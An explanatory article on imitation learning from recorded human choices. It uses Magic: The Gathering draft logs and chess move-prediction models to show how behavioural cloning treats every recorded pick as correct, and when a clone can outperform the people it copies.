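# Learning from recorded human choices: what happens when players' picks are treated as correct

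## What a draft record contains and when a pick counts as correct

Imitation learning is the branch of machine learning in which a system learns to act by copying recorded behaviour. The records can be chess moves, the joystick commands of a person steering a robot, or the rulings of judges. The simplest method treats each recorded choice as the right answer for its situation. But people make mistakes, pursue aims that the system's builders do not share, and sometimes act on knowledge that isn't in the record. Researchers disagree about how much this matters and what to do when it does.

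Card drafting is a compact example of the problem. The public records cover well over a hundred million choices, which lead to games that players won or lost.

### How a draft works

*Magic: The Gathering* is a collectible card game in which two players duel, each with their own deck. In a booster draft, players build their decks from sealed packs. Eight players each open a pack, take one card and pass the rest to the left, repeating this until the packs are empty. They then do the same with a second pack, passing right, and a third, passing left. A pack holds 13 to 15 cards depending on the set (a release of several hundred cards), so each player makes 39, 42 or 45 picks, according to *Predicting Drafted Deck Strength for "Magic: the Gathering"* (Rigaux and Kashima, 2026).

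Each player then builds a deck of at least 40 cards. Usually about 17 are basic lands, which supply the resource for playing the other cards and don't have to be drafted. That leaves room for about 23 drafted cards, and the other 16 to 22 picks mostly go unused.

Cards come in five colours, and a deck that mixes too many is hard to play, so a card's value depends heavily on what the player already holds. Drafters also can't see what their neighbours took. Ward, Mills and colleagues (2020), who published an early large dataset of drafts, count this hidden information among the features that make drafting hard for machines. Drafters can still guess from the cards they receive. If strong red cards keep arriving late, for example, the players upstream are probably not collecting red. A 15-card pack comes back after eight picks with seven cards left, so a drafter may pass a card hoping to get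 it on the return.

On *MTG Arena*, the main digital version of the game, the players then join a queue and face opponents who may not have sat at the same table (Ramos, 2026, *Embarrassingly Causal*). In the events behind Rigaux and Kashima's data, a player keeps playing a deck until it has seven wins or three losses.

### What a 17Lands log holds and what it lacks

17Lands is a website that collects Arena logs from players who install its tracking program, and it publishes them as anonymised bulk files. Ward (2026), in *DraftFM*, gathered the draft files for 32 sets, from April 2021 to June 2026, and counted 169.9 million picks. (This is Brian Ward, not the lead author of the 2020 dataset; DraftFM is a network that predicts picks even in sets it never trained on.)

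Each row records one pick. For example, a row might show that a gold-ranked player who already held three named cards took one of the twelve on offer at the fourth pick of the first pack, and finished the event with five wins and three losses. Two long blocks of columns contain most of this information: one counts the copies of each card in the pack on offer, and the other counts the copies in the player's pool (the cards already taken). The row also has identifiers for the draft and the event, and two rough measures of the player's history (games played and share of games won).

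*Getting started with 17lands data in R* (2024), a tutorial for hobbyists, explains that 17Lands protects players' privacy by sorting them into seven buckets for games played and into win-rate buckets two percentage points wide. Ward adds that 17Lands does not document the period over which it computes these two measures. Ward therefore uses them as a signal of skill rather than a calibrated estimate.

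Separate files have one row per game, with the deck, the cards the player drew, the opponent's colours and the winner. 17Lands uses these files to compute how often decks win when a given card reaches the player's hand, and many drafters consult this figure when they choose cards.

In the draft files, only the wins and losses bear directly on whether a pick was good. They are recorded for the whole draft, so the same two numbers appear on all 45 rows, and nothing divides the credit among the picks. They are also very noisy. Rigaux and Kashima simulated decks whose true chance of winning a game averaged 53%, with a standard deviation of five points, and had each deck play until it reached seven wins or three losses. The correlation between a deck's true chance of winning and its observed win rate was about 0.23.

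As Ramos points out, 17Lands has no record of what the other players at the table saw and took unless they also use the tracker. Most do not. State of the Format, a newsletter on draft data, estimated that the site captured about 11% of drafts in the main single-game format and about 21% in the best-of-three format during the first weeks of the set *Aetherdrift*. The log also doesn't record why a player took a card. A drafter who took a weak card because it was missing from their collection, or who clicked on it by mistake, leaves the same kind of row as a drafter who thought it was the strongest card in the pack. Each row includes the result that followed the pick, but not the results that would have followed if the drafter had taken a different card.

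The log overrepresents skilled players. *UrzaGPT* (2025), a study of language models as drafters, remarks that people who download a tracker tend to be proficient and invested in the game. Rigaux and Kashima put their average win rate at around 55%, and the most common win-rate bucket in the tutorial's example file of 823,614 games is 56%. A system that copies these logs therefore learns from better-than-average players, but it still copies many picks that are not good.

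An earlier paper, *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic* (2021), used 107,949 drafts from Draftsim, a website where people practise drafting. Draftsim's cards have no market value, which removes one motive for strange picks. But the records stop before anyone plays a game, so researchers can't use them to find out whether a popular card was a good one.

### Training on the picks

A *policy* is a rule that gives the probability of each available choice in each situation; π(a | s) is the probability of choosing option a in situation s. A *demonstrator* is a person or program whose recorded choices are used for training. A *label* is the answer treated as correct for a given situation during training. In a draft log, the label is the card the player took. *Behavioural cloning* trains a policy, called a clone, to predict the demonstrators' recorded choices. It uses supervised learning, which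 fits a model to examples with known answers.

The situation s is whatever the builder feeds in, and this can be less than the player knew. DraftFM's input consists of the current pack, the pool, the position in the draft, the format and the skill buckets. A player who remembers passing two excellent blue cards a few picks ago has a reason to avoid blue that this input omits. (The log does allow a fuller picture, since the rows of one draft share an identifier, and Rigaux and Kashima's model uses the earlier picks in order.)

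In the robotics textbook *An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning*, Santana (2025) writes that behavioural cloning assumes the expert acts optimally, so the demonstrated action can be treated as the correct one. Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026) make a weaker assumption about imitation learning in *Principles of Robot Autonomy*, where the expert's behaviour should be optimal "or at least good". Santana adds that human demonstrators overshoot turns and hesitate, and that even a perfect imitation of them can then perform badly.

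The usual training objective is the *log loss*, also known as cross-entropy. Given M recorded picks, where a_j is the card that the player took in situation s_j, training looks for the policy that minimises

L(π) = −(1/M) · Σ ln π(a_j | s_j), summing over j = 1, …, M.

Each term is small when the policy gave a high probability to the card the player took. A probability of one half contributes 0.69 to the sum, and a probability of one in twenty contributes 3.0. Minimising the average is the same as finding the policy that makes the recorded picks most likely, if the picks are treated as independent.

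Now suppose that one situation recurs many times with three cards on offer, and that players take card A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Write p for these human shares and q for the policy's probabilities. The average loss in this situation is

−(p_A ln q_A + p_B ln q_B + p_C ln q_C), where q_A + q_B + q_C = 1.

Slightly increasing a card's probability q lowers the loss at the rate p/q, and slightly decreasing it raises the loss at the same rate. So if two cards have different ratios, moving probability to the card with the higher ratio reduces the loss. At the minimum, all three ratios must be equal, and because the p's and the q's each add up to 1, the common ratio is 1. The loss is therefore lowest when q = p, which means the policy takes A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%.

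Behavioural cloning counts every pick as correct in that its loss is lowest when the policy takes each card as often as the players did, whether or not the card was a good pick. Suppose 50% of players took A, 30% took B and 20% took C. A policy that matches those shares has a loss of 1.03. A policy that takes A 80% of the time and each of the others 10% of the time has a loss of 1.26. If it takes B 80% of the time instead, the loss is 1.68, even if B is by far the best card.

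Actual training only approximates this. The exact combination of pack and pool almost never recurs, so the network has to estimate the shares by generalising from similar situations. Builders also smooth the labels deliberately. DraftFM trains toward a target that puts 95% of its weight on the recorded pick and spreads the other 5% evenly over the pack, which in the three-card case would move the minimiser to about 49%, 30% and 21%. Ward justifies this by calling the recorded pick "an observation rather than a uniquely correct answer". Shares of 50, 30 and 20 could also come either from players who all waver between the cards or from three groups who each consistently prefer a different card. Training produces the same clone in both cases, and no amount of this kind of data would resolve the ambiguity.

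### Outcome, action value and the optimal pick

*UrzaGPT* describes pick prediction as a noisy problem without an objectively correct answer. The log contains no such answer, but the description is less true of the game, where a correct pick can be defined by its consequences if the definition carefully accounts for what happens after the pick.

The *outcome* is the final result the choices were meant to influence, here the share of games won with the drafted deck. The *action value* of a card is the expected outcome of taking it now and then continuing in a stated way. Ramos writes the corresponding quantity for a draft as Pr(win | do(C_t = c)), the probability of winning a later match if the player takes card c at pick t. The "do" means that the pick is set to c by intervention. The result can differ from the average for players who chose c on their own, because those players may be stronger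 than the rest or may already have had a pool that suited the card. Ramos quotes the former professional Sam Black on a card whose win rate overstates its strength because it "just happens to make it into good decks".

The *optimal pick* is the available choice with the highest action value, for a stated way of continuing. The qualification matters because a card's value depends on what the player does after taking it. Sierkovitz, in *Learning Draft From Top 17Lands Players' Data*, compared the win rates of individual cards for the site's strongest and weakest regular users, who win 60.7% and roughly 50% of their games. On average, a card's win rate is ten points higher for the strong group. Clockwork Drawbridge's is fifteen points higher, although both groups play it equally often. Sierkovitz's explanation is that strong players put the Drawbridge in decks with two particular cards that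 reward it, while weaker players often play it without them. Tattered Apparition shows the opposite pattern. It wins 51% for the weaker group, above that group's average, and 54.6% for the stronger group, below theirs.

These are observed win rates rather than action values, and some of the pattern may come from which decks the cards end up in. Still, the mechanism is plausible. The Drawbridge may be the best card in a pack if the drafter later finds its partners, and a wasted pick otherwise. A recommendation that is correct under perfect later play can therefore lose games for a player who won't draft that way. For an automated drafter, the best pick depends on the picks it will actually make later.

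### Three cards, three policies

In the earlier example, players take A 50% of the time, B 30% and C 20%. Suppose we also know each card's action value, which logs don't contain directly. This is the percentage of games the deck wins if the player takes that card and then drafts and plays as the recorded players usually do. The action values are 54% for A, 57% for B and 52% for C. The numbers are invented for easy arithmetic. B is the optimal pick, but 70% of players take a different card.

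A policy can sample from the clone's probabilities, taking each card as often as people do, which gives an expected result of 0.5 × 54 + 0.3 × 57 + 0.2 × 52 = 54.5%. It can instead always take the most probable card, which here is A, for an expected result of 54%. Such systems are usually scored by *pick agreement*, the share of situations in which the policy's top choice is the one the human made.

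| Policy | Probabilities for A, B, C | Pick agreement | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sample from the clone | 50%, 30%, 20% | 50% | 54.5% |
| Always take the most popular card | 100%, 0%, 0% | 50% | 54% |
| Always take the optimal pick | 0%, 100%, 0% | 30% | 57% |

Sampling matches the players' average result exactly because it reproduces their choices. Following the majority does slightly worse because it discards the good picks of the minority who took B along with the bad picks of the minority who took C. Of the three policies, the one that wins most has the lowest agreement with the players' picks.

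Whether the majority is a good guide depends on the kind of mistake people make. A *random error* varies from person to person and occasion to occasion, and a *shared error* is one that most demonstrators make in the same direction. If the players who miss B spread their picks over many other cards, B would still be the most popular card, and the majority would be right. In the example, half of the players pick the same wrong card, which is enough to make it the clone's top choice.

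A drafter would need to play a great many events to find out that B is better. By the formula Rigaux and Kashima use for the seven-win rule, a deck that wins 57% of its games reaches seven wins in about 18% of events, and a deck that wins 54% does so in about 14%. With a difference that small, one event gives a drafter almost no evidence of which card is better.

*Reinforcement learning* trains a policy to raise its expected outcome, using either its own trials or logged results. A 17Lands file allows only the latter, because it is *offline data*, a fixed set of records to which the learner can't add new trials. Nobody can return to a 2023 draft, take card B instead of card A and play the games, so using old logs to estimate how a new policy would have done (*off-policy evaluation*) requires its own methods. A draft is also a sequence of up to 45 decisions, a number called its *horizon*,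 and each pick changes the pool that later picks have to fit.

### Five views and three questions

Researchers and builders have taken five positions on how to use records like these. The first is that the goal is to match people, so a clone with shares of 50, 30 and 20 has succeeded. The second is that the goal is to choose well, but it expects individual mistakes to average out once training pools enough demonstrators. The third keeps human choices as labels but weights or corrects the flawed ones. The fourth drops the labels and trains on results instead. The fifth also trains on results, but uses human choices to guide the learner, for instance by giving it a starting point or keeping it close to what people do.

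These positions differ on whether an odd choice is a mistake, a sign of a different aim, or evidence that the player knew something the record omits. They also differ on whether small errors grow over a sequence of decisions, and on whether to judge a policy by how often its picks match the recorded ones or by its final results.

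## The view that matching people is the goal

A drafter who practises on a computer is usually preparing to play against people, and needs opponents who overlook the same cards people do. For that purpose, a human mistake is a correct label. In the three-card example, card B is the best card in the pack, but only 30% of players choose it. If three human drafters in a row each have a 30% chance of taking B, it gets past all three about a third of the time (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7 ≈ 0.34). Opponents who always made the optimal pick would never pass it, so someone who trained against them would learn not to expect cards that arrive fairly often in real drafts.

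Draftsim, which supplied the drafts for Ward, Mills and colleagues' dataset, says that project aimed to imitate players rather than build the best decks. To show what can happen when bots are predictable, it cites the set *Throne of Eldraine*, in which players learned to exploit how bots handled a card called Merfolk Secretkeeper. Drafters could then face the same kind of deck match after match.

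Predicting human moves is also useful for teaching. A chess coach wants to know which mistake a beginner is likely to make in a position, and an engine that gives only the best move doesn't show this. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) lists tutoring among the reasons to predict human moves, along with tracing how players improve and reproducing natural mistakes. *Learning to Imitate with Less* (Tang, Jiao and colleagues, 2025) explicitly aims to learn a "flawed, human value function", meaning a person's imperfect sense of which positions are good. Chess programs overtook the best humans more than 20 years ago, so strong moves are easy to get, but models of how people go wrong are harder to find.

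Ward describes DraftFM as a discrete-choice model, the kind economists have long used to predict which of several options people will choose. In such a model no choice is incorrect, though some are less probable than others.

### Predicting picks within one set

Ward, Mills and colleagues compared five drafting programs on 107,949 simulated drafts of *Core Set 2019* (M19), a set of 265 cards. A program that picked at random matched the human 22% of the time on average. Packs shrink with each pick, so its chance of a match rose from 1/15 at the first pick to 1/14 at the second and to certainty at the last. A program that took the rarest card matched 30.5% of the time.

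Draftsim's own bot reached 44.5%. It adds experts' card ratings to a preference for colours it already holds, exploring several colours early before committing. Another program favoured cards that people often draft together, and scored 43.4%. A neural network scored highest, at 48.7%. It took in how many copies of each of 265 cards were in the pool and gave every card a score, but only the scores for cards in the pack were used. It had no information about colours or rules text.

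Four points is a modest gain over hand-tuned ratings. According to Draftsim, the middle of each pack probably lowers the scores, because the remaining cards are close in strength and players choose differently. This disagreement limits how often any policy can match players' picks. In the three-card example, no policy can exceed 50%, because only half of the players take the most popular card. The limit for a whole draft is hard to measure, since the same combination of pack and pool almost never recurs.

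*Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic* replaced the question "which of 265 cards?" with "which of these two cards goes better with this pool?" The method, *contextual preference ranking*, uses a network that turns any set of cards, or any single card, into a point in a space of 256 dimensions. Each training example has three parts: the pool the player held (the anchor, a), the card the player took (the positive, p) and one card the player left behind (the negative, n). The network places all three in the space, and the *triplet loss* compares two distances:

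L = max(d(a, p) − d(a, n) + m, 0)

Here d is straight-line distance and m is a margin, which the researchers set to 1. Suppose the taken card is 1.4 from the pool and the rejected card is 1.1 from it. The loss is 1.4 − 1.1 + 1 = 1.3, and training adjusts the network to move the taken card closer to the pool and the rejected card farther away. Once the taken card is closer than the rejected card by at least 1, the loss is zero and the example has no further effect. A pick from a 15-card pack gives 14 such examples, one for each rejected card.

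To draft, the program computes the pool's point and takes the nearest card on offer. A nearby card is one that goes well with the pool, perhaps because it does something the other cards don't. *A Comparison of Contextual and Non-Contextual Preference Ranking for Set Addition Problems* (Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller, 2021) compared this triplet design with one that scores the two pools that would result from the two picks. The triplet design predicted picks much better.

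The triplet loss does discard something that lifelike opponents need. Suppose a pack holds only A and B, a share s of players (more than half) takes A, and A lies closer to the pool than B by a distance g. For g between −1 and 1, the average loss is

s(1 − g) + (1 − s)(1 + g) = 1 − (2s − 1)g,

which falls as g grows. Beyond g = 1 the loss rises again. The minimum is therefore at g = 1 whether 51% of players take A or 90% do. The network can learn which card the majority takes but not how large the majority is, so it has no human shares to sample from. Pick agreement doesn't register the loss, because it checks only the top choice.

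### Why the same drafts gave 49% and 84%

The triplet network reached 83.8% accuracy on the M19 data, against 48.7% for the earlier network. *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic* attributes the improvement to the method, but the counts in the paper suggest the network may have scored higher because most of the picks it predicted were made by bots.

A drafter who picks from 15 cards, then 14, and so on down to one produces 14 + 13 + … + 0 = 105 pairs of a taken and a rejected card, or 315 pairs over three packs. With one human per draft, 107,949 drafts would yield about 34 million pairs, but the paper reports 217,624,680. That figure equals 86,359 × 8 × 315, and 86,359 is 80% of the drafts, the share used for training. So the researchers appear to have used all eight seats at each table.

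On Draftsim, a person practises against bots. Draftsim counts about 108,000 human drafts of M19 for July 2018, which is consistent with one person per recorded table. Seven in eight picks would then come from bots following a fixed rule, which is much easier to predict than a crowd. If the network matched only 49% of the human picks, it would need to match about 89% of the bots' picks to reach 83.8% overall. The paper describes all the drafts as human and doesn't discuss the other seats, so this is an inference from the arithmetic.

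A later result supports the same conclusion. Bertram, Fürnkranz and Müller (2024), in *Learning With Generalised Card Representations for “Magic”*, trained one network on M19 and twelve sets from 17Lands. It matched 86.3% of held-out picks in M19 and between 63% and 67% in each of the other twelve. A better method should have raised the match rate in those sets too. The M19 training file also holds 29.1 million picks, about eight times as many as one seat per draft would supply.

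The 83.8% therefore can't be compared with the 48.7% as a measure of how well a model predicts people. The figures between 60% and 70% come from real players and suggest progress, but it isn't clear how much of it is due to better networks and how much to 17Lands users being more consistent than people practising with nothing at stake.

### Predicting picks in a set the model has never seen

A network with one input per card can't handle a new set, and 17Lands publishes its logs about two weeks after release. Ward built DraftFM to cover those two weeks. It represents each card with 775 numbers, of which 391 encode printed features such as cost, colour, type and rarity. The other 384 encode the type line and rules text, with the card's name removed so it can't identify the card. The inputs don't include how often people picked a card or won with it.

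DraftFM processes every card with the same small network. It then combines each card i on offer with a summary of the pool and its other inputs to produce a score u_i. The probability of card i is exp(u_i) divided by the sum of exp(u_k) over all cards in the pack. Training on 149 million picks from 29 sets took about three hours.

Ward kept three sets out of training. DraftFM matched 50.8% of players' picks in *The Brothers' War*, 60.4% in *Foundations* and 56.7% in *Marvel Super Heroes*. Without the forced picks, where only one card is left, the figures are 47.3%, 57.3% and 53.3%. Ward calls the three sets development sets because they helped decide the size of the network, and warns that the results are therefore somewhat optimistic. The effect is probably slight, since the three network sizes Ward tried differed in accuracy by less than one percentage point on every set.

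Language models can also read a new card on the day it appears. According to Ward's account of *UrzaGPT*, GPT-4o matched 43% of players' picks in one set without any training on drafts, and did worse when the prompt included the cards' full rules text. Open models with 7 to 8 billion parameters couldn't choose legal cards until they had trained on a million picks from the set. One then matched 66.2% of picks, but the small networks still did better and needed far less computing power to run.

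| System | Picks used for the test | Pick agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Ward, Mills and colleagues' network | M19, human drafters | 48.7% |
| Contextual preference ranking, 2021 | M19, apparently including bots | 83.8% |
| Contextual preference ranking, 2024 | Twelve 17Lands sets seen in training | 63–67% |
| Contextual preference ranking, 2024 | *The Brothers' War*, unseen, with usage statistics | 55.4% |
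| *UrzaGPT* | One 17Lands set seen in training | 66.2% |
| DraftFM | 29 sets seen in training | 68.6% |
| DraftFM | Three unseen sets | 50.8%, 60.4%, 56.7% |

Bertram and colleagues' 2024 model scored 55.4% on *The Brothers' War*, compared with DraftFM's 50.8%, but it used the new cards' pick rates and win rates, which don't exist on release day. The set also affects the score, since the same DraftFM network scores almost ten points higher on *Foundations* than on *The Brothers' War*. Changing the network's size made far less difference.

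If bots are meant to be realistic opponents, the model's probabilities matter more than its top choice. On the unseen sets, DraftFM overestimated how often players would take the card it ranked first, by about seven to eight percentage points in the first pack and three to six in the third. Bots that sampled from these probabilities would take that card somewhat too often, and a table of bots would draft more alike than a table of people.

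### One chess model for weak and strong players

A table of beginners drafts differently from a table of experts, so building a good imitation requires specifying whom to imitate. Chess researchers have gone furthest with this, because online players have ratings. Maia (2020) used a separate network for each rating band. Maia-2 (Tang and colleagues, 2024) used a single network that processes each position together with a learned list of numbers (an *embedding*) for the player's rating band. There are 11 bands, from below 1100 to above 2000, so players rated 2050 and 2700 get the same embedding.

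Maia-3, the model that Monroe and colleagues introduce, replaces the bands with a sliding scale. It learns one embedding for a rating of 0 and another for a rating of 5000, and mixes them for a player rated k:

e_k = γ · e_weak + (1 − γ) · e_strong, where γ = (5000 − k)/5000.

A player rated 1500 gets 70% of the weak embedding and 30% of the strong one, and a player rated 2500 gets half of each. The network receives one mixture for the player to move and one for the opponent, along with a description of the board.

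The label is always the move the player made. Suppose weak players often capture a pawn that strong players leave alone because taking it loses a piece. The training loss is lowest if the network makes the capture probable at low ratings and improbable at high ones. After training, a user can change the rating for the same position to see what players of another strength would probably do. The researchers also rebalanced the training games so that the middle ratings, where most games are played, wouldn't dominate.

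Maia-3 matched 57.1% of human moves in 884,049 positions from fast games on the site Lichess. The previous best model, Allie, reached 55.9% with more than four times as many parameters and a search through possible continuations. Maia-2 reached 52.0% and the original Maia 51.6%. The test leaves out each game's first ten moves, which a model can memorise, and positions after a player has run short of time.

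Some of the gain comes from showing Maia-3 the seven previous positions as well as the current one. The best chess move depends only on the position on the board, apart from details such as castling rights and repetitions. But earlier moves help predict what a person will play, because people form plans and reveal weaknesses.

Two players with the same rating can have different styles, and Tang and colleagues doubt that a mixture of weak and strong play can capture those styles. Their model, Maia4All, gives each person a separate embedding. It trains on players with many recorded games, finds the one who most resembles the newcomer, and adjusts that player's embedding to fit the newcomer's games. With 20 games, the model's agreement with the newcomer's moves rose from 51.4% to 53.2%. An earlier method needed 5,000 games, or roughly 1,000 hours of play, for a comparable gain.

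### When a prediction becomes advice

Monroe and colleagues also trained their design on games that the chess engine Leela Chess Zero played against itself. The resulting network raised the engine's strength by more than 100 rating points and helped it beat Stockfish, usually considered the strongest engine, in several tournaments. The researchers conclude that human compatibility and strong play don't have to conflict. That holds for the architecture, but they trained a separate model for each goal, on different labels, so a user still has to choose between predicting a person's move and finding a winning one.

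Researchers on drafting mostly acknowledge that matching human picks is different from picking the best card. Agreement with people is evidence about card quality only to the extent that people choose well. Ward writes that agreement with a human pick doesn't show that the pick was correct or that the predicted card maximises the win rate. Bertram and colleagues noted in 2024 that human decisions are not necessarily correct or consistent, yet they take 55% agreement on unseen cards as evidence of "a deep understanding of card quality and strategy". *Predicting Human Card Selection in Magic* calls the recorded picks "the ground truth for which card is best" but concedes in the next sentence that human choices are far from perfect.

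The distinction between imitating players and advising them is also unclear in products. Draftsim uses the same logic for its simulated opponents and its draft assistant, though that logic rests on experts' ratings rather than cloned picks. Ward presents DraftFM as a draft advisor for release day.

If everyone in the three-card example follows an assistant that recommends the clone's top card, they all take A and win slightly less on average than if they had chosen for themselves. The advice hurts the players who would have correctly taken B. In a practice opponent, the same preference for A would accurately reflect how people play.

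A model's ranking can also mislead for reasons unrelated to what people believe. The 2021 triplet network rates cards by their distance from an empty pool. It ranked Goblin Trashmaster third in M19, while two experts ranked the card 51st and 112th. According to the paper, this is partly because rare cards turn up more often than the scarcer "mythic" ones, so the training data contains more examples of people taking them, and the two kinds never appear in the same pack. A model can score high on agreement despite such an error, because the test packs never contain both kinds either.

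The score also doesn't measure how well the players drafted. Towards Data Science's *Teaching an AI to Draft Magic* describes models trained separately on 2,130 drafts from the site Magic Flooey and a larger collection from Draftsim. Both reached similar accuracy. Each score compares a model's picks with those of the players it learned from, so the scores could be equally high even if one group drafted much worse than the other.

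### Asking for a strong player's pick

Ward addresses this by conditioning the advice on skill. DraftFM learns from every player's picks, but its recommendations use skill inputs that describe a strong, experienced drafter. The exported version defaults to a win rate of about 66% and at least 1,000 games. If drafters like that take card B 60% of the time, B becomes the top recommendation even though most players prefer A. This makes better use of the records than deleting weaker players' picks, which still help the network learn how cards relate to one another.

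Some evidence suggests that the result resembles informed opinion. About 36 hours before the set *The Hobbit* became available on Arena, Ward published a ranking of its cards, conditioned on a win rate of at least 55% and at least 100 games. The ranking agreed with six expert reviewers about as much as they agreed with each other. The reviewers hadn't had much chance to play the set either, so they could all be wrong about the same card.

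Conditioning removes only the mistakes that strong players have stopped making, so any they share with everyone else remain. It also relies on win rate, which is a crude measure of skill because it reflects how well someone plays the games as well as how well they draft. Some people in the top buckets may be ordinary drafters who play very well. Strong players' picks also may not suit a weaker player, as with Clockwork Drawbridge.

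Experts are also harder to predict early in the draft. Ward corrects agreement for chance with the formula (agreement − b)/(1 − b), where b is the score of random picks at that point in the draft. After this correction, DraftFM's first-pick agreement with experienced, high-win-rate drafters was 2.8, 3.6 and 5.3 points lower than its agreement with all drafters on the three unseen sets. The gap was absent for most of the third pack. Experts may disagree more among themselves at the start, or the model may not fully distinguish them from other drafters. In either case, the "strong player's pick" is least certain when the pool is empty and a newcomer to the set has the least information.

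The skill setting also goes higher than the training data. Maia-3's formula accepts a rating of 4000, but the strongest humans are rated around 3000, so no recorded game shows how a 4000-rated person plays. At that setting, the network extrapolates from weaker players, and there are no recorded moves to check its output against.

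## The view that individual mistakes average out

Zachary Witten trained an early neural drafting program on 2,130 Magic Flooey drafts and described it in Towards Data Science. The program matched about 60% of the players' picks. Witten then read through some of the test drafts and tended to prefer the program's choice where it differed from the player's. This is surprising, because the program was trained only to predict what players would pick.

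Witten's explanation, under the heading "Unfounded Speculation", is an analogy with guessing how many jelly beans are in a jar. If a thousand people guess, the average of their guesses is closer to the truth than a typical guess. Similarly, every drafter overrates some cards and underrates others, so these errors might cancel out in a network trained on all of them.

The jelly-bean effect is partly arithmetic. The error of the average guess can never exceed the average size of the individual errors, and it is smaller only if some people guess too high and others too low. Suppose the jar holds 1,000 beans. Guesses of 800, 900 and 1,300 are off by 200 on average, but their mean is exactly right. If the guesses are instead 600, 700 and 800, all too low, they are off by 300 on average and so is their mean.

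Witten's impression of the program's picks is weak evidence that drafters' mistakes average out. Witten was the only judge, knew which picks were the program's, and had no match results to check them against. A decent player's taste is also probably close to the majority's, so a program that returns the majority's pick would look good to such a judge even where the majority is wrong. Witten admits to being biased and asks readers to look at the picks for themselves.

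### How a clone could beat everyone it copies

Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, worked out when the idea holds. They suppose that there are k demonstrators with policies π_1, …, π_k, and that each is equally likely to have supplied the label in any situation. With unlimited data and a flexible enough network, the clone's probabilities are the average of theirs:

π̄(a | s) = (1/k) · Σ π_i(a | s), summing over i = 1, …, k.

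Every choice has a reward, such as the chance of winning after a chess move. R(π) is a policy's expected reward, averaged over a set of test situations. *Transcendence* means that the trained policy has a higher expected reward than the best single demonstrator, that is, R(clone) > max R(π_i).

A policy that samples from the clone's probabilities can't outperform the best player it was trained on. Expected reward is linear in the probabilities, so the clone's expected reward, R(π̄), is the average of the players' expected rewards, R(π_1), …, R(π_k), and an average can't exceed the largest number in it. If three drafters find the best card 53%, 55% and 57% of the time, the sampled clone finds it 55% of the time, less often than the strongest drafter.

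The way around this is to stop sampling at the original frequencies. Builders of language models often adjust a setting called *temperature*, written τ, which changes each probability p_a to

p_a^(1/τ) / Σ p_b^(1/τ), summing over all available choices b.

At τ = 1 the probabilities are unchanged. As τ falls towards zero, the probability of the most likely choice approaches 1. (Zhang and colleagues' propositions use a slightly different formula with the same limit.) Low-temperature sampling therefore acts as a vote among the demonstrators, in which the option with the most support wins even if it has less than half. Zhang and colleagues prove that some low temperature achieves transcendence if and only if always taking the top choice does, so transcendence depends on whether the most popular choices are better than the best demonstrator's.

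Suppose packs of four cards come in two kinds. In the first, every demonstrator takes the best card 70% of the time and each of the other three 10% of the time. The errors are random, and the most common pick is always the best card. In the second, demonstrators share an error, with 55% of picks going to the same wrong card and 45% to the best one, so the most common pick is always wrong.

| Temperature | Best card taken, random errors | Best card taken, shared error |
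|---|---|---|
| 1 (original frequencies) | 70% | 45% |
| 0.5 | 94% | 40% |
| 0.1 | almost 100% | 12% |
| Approaching 0 | 100% | 0% |

Lowering the temperature makes the clone favor the demonstrators' most common choice. If their errors are random, that choice can be right even when the demonstrators are usually wrong. In one proposition, Zhang and colleagues consider a single demonstrator who chooses at random with probability ρ and correctly otherwise. With four cards and ρ = 0.9, the demonstrator picks the best card 32.5% of the time (10% plus a quarter of 90%) and each of the others 22.5% of the time, so the clone's top choice is always right. Another proposition concerns specialists. If ten drafters each know a different tenth of the situations and guess in the rest, their combined picks have the same shares. The clone's top choice is then right in every situation, although each drafter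 is right only about a third of the time.

Real records presumably mix both kinds of pack. Let w be the share of packs with the shared error, and suppose that all demonstrators are equally good. Each picks the best card in 0.7(1 − w) + 0.45w = 0.7 − 0.25w of packs, and the top choice is the best card in 1 − w. The top choice is therefore right more often than the demonstrators when w is below 0.4. At w = 0.2, the demonstrators are right 65% of the time and the top choice 80%. A clone can choose better overall than everyone it learned from and still always be wrong in a fifth of situations, and its pick agreement doesn't identify which ones.

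Adding more demonstrators won't fix that fifth. *Odds Law* (2026) proves a general version of this result for votes that are either right or wrong. Let S stand for whatever the voters have in common, such as a misleading situation or the same training, and let p(S) be the chance that each voter is right given S. As the number of voters grows, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(S) is below one half. If a shared influence never pushes p(S) below one half, the majority still becomes reliable, but it can take many more voters. If the correlation between votes is 0.1, a thousand voters settle on an answer no more reliably than about ten independent ones.

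A majority vote among language models doesn't remove the mistakes that most of them share. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of 15 models answered 84.3% of questions correctly, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) fitted a statistical model of correlated voting to 28 language models on four tasks. In such a model, some error remains however large the committee grows. Language models learn from overlapping text, though, so they may share more mistakes than people do.

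### The chess test

Zhang and colleagues tested their propositions with a network called ChessFormer. They trained three versions on human Lichess games played between January and October 2023, using players rated up to 1000, 1300 and 1500. Each version had 50 million parameters and learned to predict the next character in the written record of a game, without being given the rules or shown a board. A version lost the game if it failed to produce a legal move in five attempts.

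To rate each version, the researchers had it play 100 games against each of three levels of Stockfish. At a temperature of 0.001, the versions trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500, though the paper also gives a figure of roughly 1450 for the first. A rating of 1500 is about 500 points above the best player in the first version's data. As the theory predicts, the advantage disappeared at higher temperatures. The version trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the players in its data at any temperature.

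The comparison with people is indirect. Players earn their Lichess ratings against other people, while ChessFormer's rating depends on Stockfish's, which the researchers estimated by having Stockfish play the Maia bots. An error of about 50 points would be unsurprising, but it wouldn't explain a gap of 500.

To find where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the version trained on the weakest players had played at low temperature. For each move it made, they sampled 100 alternatives at the original frequencies. By Stockfish's estimate, lowering the temperature raised the chance of winning by 2.15 percentage points on average, from 37.8% to about 40%. The gains were uneven, exceeding five points in some positions. Zhang and colleagues think that a weak player often plays reasonably until one serious blunder, and that different players blunder in different places,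 so a vote among them removes the blunders.

Averaging out individual mistakes doesn't make the moves perfect. The share that matched Stockfish's first choice rose from 22.6% to 29.6%, so even the improved policy usually played a different move. A vote can only select a move that some of the voters support, and Zhang and colleagues stress that they found no sign of solutions a human expert couldn't devise.

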